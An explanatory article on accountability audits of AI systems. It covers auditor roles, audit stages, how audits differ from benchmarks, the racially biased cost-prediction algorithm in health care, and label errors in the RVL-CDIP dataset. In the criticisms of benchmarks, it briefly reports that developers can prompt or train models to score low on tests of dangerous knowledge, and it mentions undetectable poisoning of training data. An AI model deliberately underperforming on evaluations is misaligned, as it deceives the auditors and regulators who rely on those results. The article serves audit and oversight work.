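# Accountability audits of AI systems: training data, security and bias

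## What is an accountability audit of an AI system?

An accountability audit of an AI system is an independent assessment of a particular system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, so that someone has to answer for the result. Journalists, academics, consultancies, regulators and companies' own staff audit systems ranging from tools that score job applicants to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In a widely cited case from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The practice is young and its vocabulary is unsettled. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field, one interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, called AI auditing an "aspirational category".

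### The parts an auditor may examine

A hiring tool, for example, starts with training data, which are a company's records of past applicants and who got the job. Software finds patterns in the records and stores them as a large set of numbers, the trained model, which can then score new applicants. A vendor builds a product around the model, with a screen for recruiters and a cut-off score. An organisation runs the product and decides who checks it and who reads the complaints. A fault can occur in any of these parts. The records may reflect old prejudices, or the model may be sound but the cut-off badly chosen.

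One company often trains a large language model and many others build products on it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes audits on three levels: the governance of the provider, the model before its release, and each application built on it. Findings on one level inform the audits on the others. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides academic audits into audits of data, audits of models and products, and "ecosystem" audits, which cover the people and institutions around a system. In one ecosystem audit, researchers held workshops with families and front-line staff affected by child welfare algorithms.

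Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They compare this with aerospace, where the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after failures in both the review of the control software and the training of pilots. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it represented the whole. They want auditors of the leading AI developers to examine the entire company, partly because a model can cause harm without being released, for example through theft or use inside the firm.

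### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the AI literature has adopted this definition, which is narrower than the everyday use of the word for almost any kind of good conduct. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in every case and can be as informal as bad publicity. Transparency alone does not amount to accountability in this sense, because a company can publish a document that no particular body has the task of scrutinising.

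For AI, the actor is the organisation. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, so only the people and companies that design and deploy them can answer for them. The forum might be a regulator, a court or a company's board. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a separate party, since the people a system harms are often neither its makers nor its regulators, and may have to go through the courts. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, notes that work on accountable AI tends to focus on getting information from the actor and often leaves out the debate that should follow.

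Someone other than the auditor can impose the consequences. Bovens gives the example of public audit offices, which can expose waste but usually cannot order anyone to stop it; parliament has to put pressure on the minister. Most AI auditors similarly supply findings that somebody else has the power to act on. If the findings reach nobody with that power, the accountability relation is incomplete, even if the measurements are good.

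### Four conditions for an audit

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability.

Independence means that the auditors work separately from the team that built the system, though both may have the same employer. Some definitions are stricter. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), which models AI audits on financial ones, requires auditors either to have no contract with the audited organisation or to work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

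An audit's target must be specific and named, and ideally in real use. This excludes studies of toy models that researchers train to illustrate a point. Birhane and colleagues do allow stand-ins for the target. Auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested the open-source software it is built on, and many data audits examine public datasets because companies do not disclose their own. Testing a stand-in gives weaker evidence, since the commercial product may differ from it in the respect that matters.

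Expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Lam and colleagues want exact criteria, which an auditor can judge unambiguously as met or unmet from the available evidence. They say this also distinguishes an audit, which ends in a determination such as pass or fail, from an impact assessment, which ends in an open-ended list of possible effects. The drawback of exact criteria is that an audit overlooks whatever they don't cover. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method. That claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained its pictures of faces.

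Requiring an audit to have accountability as its purpose excludes papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. This condition is the hardest to apply, because auditors may not state their purpose. Among the academic studies that Birhane and colleagues accepted as audits, the word "accountability" appears in only 14% of the abstracts on products and models and 9% of those on data. Other definitions emphasize method more. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as systematic and evidence-based, and typically as a check against predefined standards. A newspaper investigation in which reporters choose the standard as they work fits the definition by Birhane and colleagues better.

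### Who audits

An in-house auditor works for the audited organisation but outside the team that built the system. A contracted auditor comes from outside that organisation and works under a contract with it. An uncontracted auditor, such as a journalist, an academic or a campaign group, has no such contract. In-house auditors usually have the most access, but their employers rarely publish what they find. Uncontracted auditors are free to publish but often have access to little beyond the system's outputs.

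Writers disagree on the names for these roles. Birhane and colleagues call a contracted auditor "internal" because the contract ties the auditor to the target, while much policy writing calls the same auditor "third-party" because the auditor comes from outside the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves "third-party" for auditors with no such contract. Raji, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people may call a hired consultant a third party and yet not count the work as external oversight.

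| Kind of auditor | Birhane and colleagues | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Raji, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | internal | first-party | first-party; internal oversight |
| Contracted | internal | second-party | often "third-party", but internal oversight |
| Uncontracted | external | third-party | external oversight; by convention not an "audit" |

In its broadest sense, a third-party auditor is anyone from outside the organization being audited, with or without a contract. The term can mislead because it includes auditors paid by the organization they audit. For example, pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, contracted the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove to audit it. The company funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected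 in an open letter.

### The four stages

The pymetrics audit also shows how an audit runs. Birhane and colleagues divide the process into four stages, though not every audit includes all four.

1. **Finding the possible harms.** Auditors decide what to examine, who might suffer and in what way. They may start from complaints or from their own investigation. With a screening tool, one obvious possibility is that it passes over women or members of an ethnic minority.
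2. **Setting the standard.** The pymetrics auditors used the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants that the tool passes on. Every group's rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passed 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate would be 70% of the men's, and the tool would fail.
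3. **Analysing performance.** The auditors inspected the company's code and tested how the tool performed on deliberately biased data.
4. **Communicating the result.** They presented their methods and results at an academic conference, where others could criticise them, and did.

The last stage can go wrong even if the analysis is good. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, another screening company, by reviewing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. HireVue then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the findings.

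The stages are condensed from a list of seven in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), for which Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 AI auditing tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found plenty of tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms (45 of the 390), communicating results or pressing for change. Auditors often had to adapt existing tools or build their own.

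The timing of an audit largely determines what it can catch. Before deployment, in-house auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of the model, trace a problem to its source, and recommend that the company drop the product. The press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But auditors cannot observe a system in use before it is deployed. For a hiring system, they cannot see which people apply or whether recruiters follow the scores blindly.

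Audits after deployment can examine systems whose makers never invited scrutiny. For example, outside researchers found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But as Raji, Smart and colleagues point out, a system audited after deployment has already affected people. A single audit before release is not enough either, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding include the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change.

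### Where AI auditing comes from

AI auditing draws on several older practices. One is the field test for discrimination, in which two testers who differ in little besides, for example, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers repeat this many times to see whether the treatment differs. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to online platforms and called it algorithm auditing. Financial auditing is much older. Bovens traces the roots of accountability to 1085, when William I required English property holders to render a count of what they owned. In the 1950s corporate auditors worked by hand "around the computer", and they felt a stronger need to examine the automated systems directly only after the scandals of the 1970s. Security testing contributed the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bug bounty, a payment to outsiders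 who report them. Twitter borrowed the idea in 2021, when it published its image-cropping code and offered cash prizes for demonstrations of bias. These traditions still differ in the access they require, since a financial auditor has to see the target's books while a field tester can work without the target's permission.

### Assurance and evaluation

Assurance is how much justified confidence an audit gives in its conclusion. It depends on what the auditors could see and how much they had to take on trust. Lam and colleagues distinguish auditors who test a system directly from auditors who check the evidence of tests that the auditee ran. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues build their own framework on checking because it is cheaper at scale and because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. Brundage and colleagues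 propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues considered this not yet feasible.

"Assurance" also has a competing meaning. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow from accounting and use the word for an activity broader than an audit. In their usage, an audit looks mainly at outcomes, takes place after deployment and aims to find fault. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They concede that other writers call much of this auditing, and the difference is largely in the labels.

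Evaluation is the widest of the three terms and covers any measurement of what an AI system does. Davis and colleagues observe that much of what is called AI auditing lacks conditions that older industries require of an audit, such as independent oversight, and so is closer to evaluation. An audit and an evaluation may use the same test. For example, a selection rate for women is an evaluation result whoever calculates it. It becomes part of an audit when an independent auditor compares it with a stated criterion for a named tool, so that the vendor or employer has to answer for the difference.

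## How does an audit differ from a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Many audits use benchmarks, but a benchmark score is much narrower evidence than an audit. AI companies quote these scores when they launch a model, and the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions, so it is easy to mistake a high score for proof that a model behaves well.

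### How a benchmark is built and scored

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a combination of a task, a dataset and a metric. The task specifies what the model receives and what it should return. The dataset contains examples, each pairing an input with the desired answer, called the ground truth. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number.

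BBQ is a benchmark for social bias in language models. Each item has a short scene involving people from different social groups, a question about them and three possible answers. In many items the scene doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names one of the people anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Software gives the model every item and reports the share of its answers that match the key. Guessing would get about one in three right. Researchers can run the same items on another model and rank the two.

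People make all the important decisions about a benchmark before the test starts: what to ask, which answers count as right and how to add them up. The test then runs without them, so it takes little work to repeat, but any mistake in those decisions affects every score.

### Six points of comparison

| | Benchmark | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To compare models and track progress | To make an organisation answer for a system or practice |
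| Object | Usually a model | A named system in its setting, or the organisation behind it |
| Standard | One answer key and metric for all models, often with no pass mark | Audit criteria for this target, such as a law, a company's claim or a threshold |
| Evidence | Scores on fixed test items | Scores, but also records, code, interviews and data on real outcomes |
| Independence | Not required; developers often test their own models | Required; the auditor must be separate from the team that built the system |
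| After a bad result | A lower rank, or a score the developer leaves unpublished | The auditee has to explain itself and may face consequences |

It matters whether a test examines a model or a product, because people use products, and a product contains more than a model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested one family of models with questions from BBQ and from SafetyBench, a safety benchmark. The results differed between the programming interface that developers use and the chat window that the public uses, and they also depended on the web search settings. The study covered only one model family and one period of data collection, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other products. But a score from the programming interface is weak evidence about a chatbot until someone tests the chatbot too.

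Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that nobody can detect in the finished model. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because they cannot judge safety from the end result alone. Auditors can ask for the records of how a company collected its data, which a benchmark run on the finished model does not provide.

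A benchmark score means little without a comparison. A score of 80% is impressive if the best rival gets 60%, and alarming if the other 20% of answers are dangerous medical advice. An auditor has to set a standard for what is good enough for a particular use. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes two sources of criteria. The auditor can check the company's claims about its system, which tends to produce a yes-or-no finding, and American consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. Or the auditor can apply criteria that don't depend on the company's claims, such as a ban on discrimination. Checking claims is more straightforward, but it lets the company choose what the auditor checks.

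Independence also has drawbacks. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) acknowledges that companies' internal evaluations are currently more mature than outside ones. It also reports the argument that companies forced to publish their self-assessments would search less thoroughly for problems. NTIA still wants independent evaluations alongside internal ones, because people who evaluate their own work may be too forgiving.

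### A historical case: predicting cost instead of illness

In the 2010s, American hospitals and insurers used commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

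The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but its makers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more to treat and insurers already have the cost data. The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and could compare these scores with what happened to the patients afterwards.

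The algorithm treated Black and white patients almost identically when judged on cost, but not when judged on health. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

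Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and doctors' own prejudices. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but by predicting spending accurately, it reproduced the gap. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

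A benchmark for such tools already existed. Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, had compared more than 40 models for the Society of Actuaries, including, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the one they later studied. The comparison scored each model on how closely its predictions matched actual medical spending. It warned against relying on R-squared, the share of the variation in spending that a model explains, because a few extreme patients can distort it. It also broke down the results by health condition, age and sex, cost, insurance benefits and region, but not by race. A breakdown by race would probably have revealed nothing, because Black and white patients looked alike on spending.

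Judging models by how well they predicted cost could even have favoured the biased design. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each learned to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
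|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness ranks last when models are scored by the share of costs they capture, but first when they are scored by the share of illness they capture. Changing the label, the outcome that counts as the right answer, reverses the ranking. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* later revisited the study as a well-known case of "label bias".

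An audit could also have missed this fault. An auditor who accepted accurate cost prediction as the criterion would have passed the algorithm, whereas a benchmark scored on illness, with results by race, would have exposed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the label with the programme's purpose. They could do this because they had medical records, which few auditors get without a contract.

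They also examined what doctors did with the scores, which a test of the algorithm alone could not cover. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if the sickest of them had been picked. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected very little of the bias in the scores.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which the article does not name, only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then worked with the company on a better version, which was still planned for a future release when the article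 was published. The cooperation was voluntary, and the researchers were unpaid.

### Criticisms of benchmarks

The cost label is an example of weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what its name or its users suggest. This is a central complaint in a review by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which covers about 110 publications critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. They describe an image classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat them. An analysis of four benchmarks for fairness in language models found that their makers had left terms such as "stereotype" undefined, so nobody could say whether the tests measured them. Another study found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could present a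 more capable model as a safer one.

Companies can also raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. The simplest way is to train on the test questions, which sometimes happens by accident. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from a programming competition site. It regularly solved those published before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones they tried, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. A 2024 survey of 30 models found that only nine came with any report on overlap between training and test data. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, because OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. They argue that even if a company never trains on such material, it can spoil the test by using the material to select what to release.

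Developers can also game a benchmark by lowering a model's score. Researchers have shown that developers can prompt or train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while it performs normally elsewhere. A company might want this if a high score would bring stricter regulation.

Commercial pressure makes these problems worse. High scores attract customers and investors, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Researchers who publish a new model have little reason to dwell on its failures. Vendors also had a commercial stake in the actuaries' comparison. They supplied their software free of charge and saw the results before publication so that they could comment. One of them, Milliman, then advertised its ranking as "proof of what we've known all along" in a notice carried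 by InsuranceNewsNet, *Milliman Advanced Risk Adjustment MARA software tops the competition*. The ranking may still have been correct, but it measured how well the software predicted spending, and a hospital looking for its sickest patients needed to know how well it identified illness.

The review also covers other problems, such as a heavy concentration on English text and tests that no longer distinguish between models once they all score near the maximum. It cannot show how common these faults are, because it was designed to collect papers that criticise benchmarks and leaves out most of those that merely introduce or use them.

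### What benchmarks do better

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that benchmarks have advantages that audits often lack. A developer can run a benchmark cheaply and quickly throughout a model's development, and another team can run the same items to check the score. Benchmark results cover many models at once, whereas an employer can't learn from an audit of one hiring tool whether a rival's tool is better. Fixing the questions in advance also limits the tester's freedom to look for a preferred answer.

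Audits are hard to standardise. NTIA notes that driverless cars and software that marks exams need different audits. Trade secrets or privacy may also prevent others from repeating an audit. Obermeyer and colleagues published their code and an artificial dataset, but not the patients' records, so outsiders could not fully repeat their analysis, although the manufacturer could do so with its own data. Manheim and colleagues contrast ad hoc AI audits with inspections of drug makers in the United States, which are regular and have public results.

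In practice, though, benchmarks are less repeatable and comparable than they are supposed to be. Eriksson and colleagues cite an examination of 24 prominent benchmarks, of which only four came with scripts for reproducing the results and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Comparisons across benchmarks are even less reliable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found the same name attached to different measurements. Several benchmarks report an "F1" score, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. But they differ in what counts as a relevant case and in whether they count whole responses or single claims, so their F1 scores may not be comparable. The advantages of benchmarks are therefore strongest when one team runs one well-documented test on several models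 under the same conditions.

### Benchmarks inside audits

Many audits use benchmarks. Verma and colleagues describe technical audits as comparing a system with established benchmarks for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and safety, and note that one audit can combine this with legal and ethical checks. The auditor still has to explain why the benchmark suits the system and what score would be acceptable, and any fault in the benchmark carries over into the audit.

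Researchers have therefore begun to audit benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses an AI model to check each item in a benchmark for wrong reference answers, valid alternatives missing from the answer key, and tests that are unfair or too narrow. There are also benchmarks for auditing. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* describes AuditBench, which measures how often AI agents with various tools uncover behaviours hidden in a model.

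These second-level checks can go wrong too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied a common way of testing whether a benchmark measures what it should. The tester edits the benchmark's items and watches how the scores move. Changing the format or the wording should make little difference. Changing the feature that the benchmark is about, for instance turning a harmless statement into a toxic one, should make a large one. They summarised this as a ratio:

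ratio = A / max(F, W, 0.01)

Here A is the average change in score after edits to the feature that matters, F is the change after edits to format, and W is the change after rewording. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio well above 1 seems to be a good sign for the benchmark.

Li and colleagues ran the procedure on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, with 200 items per benchmark, and recorded every error they found in their own work. They sorted the errors into five kinds, each of which could lead to a believable but wrong conclusion.

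1. **Edits that never reach the model.** One edit changed the labels on the answer options. The newer scoring code ignored it on every item of two benchmarks, so the model saw the original text and its stability meant nothing. A check against the older code had put the failure rate at 0.2% and 1.8%.
2. **Faulty extraction of answers.** A pattern-matching program could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and marked the rest wrong. Edits that changed the model's style of writing changed how many answers the program could read.
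3. **Scoring that departs from the benchmark's rules.** CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. A score of 0.99, which looks like excellent fairness, meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
4. **Wrong estimates of uncertainty.** To see how far chance might affect a result, testers repeatedly redraw their sample of items. Each original item has to stay with its edited versions. When the code drew them separately, a ratio of about 9.5 came with an interval 26.4 wide. This is the least secure of the five examples, since it comes from an earlier run with another model and has no direct before-and-after comparison.
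5. **A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark.** On BBQ a fair model should give the same answer when the social group changes, so a fair model produces a low ratio, and so does a broken test. One model's answers did not move at all, but it had scored 0.34, close to guessing. The ratio could not separate fairness from failure.

They introduced another scoring error while fixing the first problem. The scorer checked only the 50 words the model rated most likely to come next. On most items, neither of the two answer words was among them, so the scorer used a default answer. As a result, edits to format and wording appeared to change nothing, while edits to meaning appeared to change the score by 0.2. The formula above then gives a ratio of 20, which would make the benchmark look very sensitive. They noticed the error only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

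Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such results. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark earned the top status, but none could have, because two of the checks were not yet fully in place. A single case study cannot show how often other auditors make these mistakes, but it does show that the mistakes happen and that a reader cannot see them in the final numbers. They therefore want auditors to publish a log of their errors, including what each wrong result looked like and how much the correction changed it.

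### What an audit needs beyond a score

The list of audit elements in NTIA's guidance starts with whether the system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it, and whether it performs as claimed. That first question is the one the health-care algorithm failed. The list continues:

- whether the system's risks have come down far enough, in the view of independent evaluators or by suitable benchmarks;
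- whether the data are relevant, broad enough, of good quality and of known provenance;
- whether the organisation consults the people affected, monitors the system, fixes new problems, and gives the power of internal review to someone outside the team that built or runs it;
- whether there are enough records for an evaluator to answer these questions;
- whether the organisation tells people, in plain language, that it uses AI and what the system's limits are;
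- whether those people can find out if an output is justified;
- whether the organisation contributes to a database of harmful incidents.

A benchmark can help answer the audit questions about performance and risk, but answering most of the others requires documents and interviews. NTIA does not set pass marks, so two auditors could work through the same list of questions and reach different verdicts. It therefore asks auditors to disclose their scope and method, especially while common standards are missing.

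*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns that request for disclosure into a template. An audit card accompanies the results and covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout, and specify what would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. A reader of a bias score would then learn whether the auditor tested the model or the whole product, and whether the developer paid for the test.

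Staufer and colleagues used this template to score 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside organisations. Each item received 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how they had tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None stated when its findings would expire. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that had no outside review could still get full marks for that item by saying so and explaining why. A card also depends on the auditor's honesty, and filling one in takes time that small auditing organisations may not have.

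Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the audit process, and only two about the access and resources that auditors had.

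## How do auditors judge the quality of training data?

An auditor who can read a system's training data has five questions to answer:

- Are the labels right?
- Do the data cover the people and situations that the system will meet?
- Where did the data come from?
- Did their owners agree to this use?
- Do they contain personal or illegal material?

A dataset can do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. For example, its photographs may all have accurate captions but have been collected without the photographers' permission. If a company withholds its data, auditors have to infer the contents from the finished model, which requires quite different methods.

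### Quality depends on the intended use

Auditors need to know what a system is for before they can judge its data, because accurate data can still be unsuitable for the purpose. The cost records behind the health-care algorithm, for example, were accurate but unsuitable for finding the sickest patients.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, although the duties for these systems have not yet taken effect. The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible, all in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also suit the people the system will affect and the setting where it will operate. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, needs procedures that cover:

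- design choices, and assumptions about what the data measure;
- how the data were collected and where they came from, including the original purpose of any personal data;
- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning;
- whether there are enough suitable data;
- possible biases, and steps to find and reduce them;
- gaps in the data, and ways to fill them.

Article 10 sets no maximum error rate. A European standard, prEN 18284, may supply some of the missing detail. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* says the draft defines ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined a June 2025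 version with chapters on planning, raw data, labelling, release and maintenance. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary", which was a condition for using sensitive personal data to look for bias in the Act as adopted in 2024.

The standard on datasets is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a 2026 standard on quality management among the major published ones, but not the standard on datasets. A technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), maps existing rules and standards and offers a common terminology. For now, auditors have to choose and justify their own thresholds.

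### How a label audit works

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to train and test document-sorting software. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, invoice or résumé. The collection dates from 2015 and has become the standard test for document classification. Of the 34 papers Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP. The best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%.

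The audit, published in October 2026, first examined the source of the pages, an archive of about seven million documents that American tobacco companies had to disclose in litigation. Library staff probably added the category tags, and the makers of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of the categories.

This history accounts for many of the faults. Identification codes from the litigation appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier given only features of these codes gets 69% of the labels right. Repeated scanning put some pages into the archive more than once. Larson and Leach advise auditors of any dataset to find out first how it was assembled, so that they know what to look for. They acknowledge that their evidence for this comes from a single collection.

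Reviewers need a definition of each category to judge whether a label is wrong, so Larson and Leach had to write the missing category definitions. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and looked for borderline cases. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the pages labelled "budget" and 3.8% of those labelled "invoice", so the new rules assign cheques to "budget".

The next decision is how much to read. An earlier study by Larson and others had reviewed a sample of 16,000 training pages, 1,000 per category. It estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong and that another 1.7% of pages had several valid labels. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

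margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the estimated error rate and n is the number of pages in the sample. With p = 0.081 and n = 16,000, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points.

For the new audit, seven undergraduate volunteers inspected all 400,000 pages. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages, each from a single category, and marked each label "yes", "no" or "unsure" against the written criteria. The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure" but only some of the "yes" answers, so any remaining mistakes are more likely to be errors that the reviewers missed than false alarms.

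Auditors also have to measure how far reviewers disagree, because an error rate means little if another reviewer would have reached a different one. Larson and Leach used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of judgements on which reviewers agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If C were 50%, reviewers who agreed 87% of the time would have a kappa of 0.74. Larson and Leach found a kappa of 0.74 on 1,500 pages from five categories. By convention this counts as substantial agreement, though many labels are still disputable.

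| Verdict | Meaning | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The page fits none of the 16 categories | 5.17% |
| Wrong | A different category fits | 3.84% |
| Mixed | The page fits its category and at least one other | 1.49% |
| Unsure | The reviewers could not settle the matter | 0.98% |

The first three rows add up to an error rate of about 10.5%. On the 40,000 test pages, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. The rate varied by category, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

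Larson and Leach concede that another team would draw some of the category boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. They moved 3,253 pages, about 0.8% of the collection, from "letter" to "memo". Even if all those pages were letters, the overall error rate would still be above 9%.

These errors make models' scores on the collection less reliable. A model can reach 98.8% on such a test only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. Successive versions of one leading model differ by less than a point, so the published results don't show which top model is most accurate.

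The audit does not make anyone responsible for fixing these problems. Larson and Leach released corrected labels themselves, but the old collection is still available elsewhere and researchers can keep using it. Published results are also hard to correct. Larson and Leach found no copy of the trained classifier for 26 of the 34 papers, so anyone who wants to score one of those classifiers against the new labels has to retrain it.

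### Why automated detection missed most of the errors

Reading 400,000 pages took the seven volunteers about two years, so software that finds bad labels would be very useful. Larson and Leach tested a common method called confident learning. It uses a model trained on the existing labels to estimate how probable each category is for each page. If the model assigns a high probability to a category other than the page's label, the software flags the label as a likely error.

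Across 11 different models, the method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels on the test pages were wrong, while human reviewers had found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. It caught 10.5% to 22.8% of those wrong or doubtful labels. Of the pages it flagged, 39.7% to 57.1% had a bad label.

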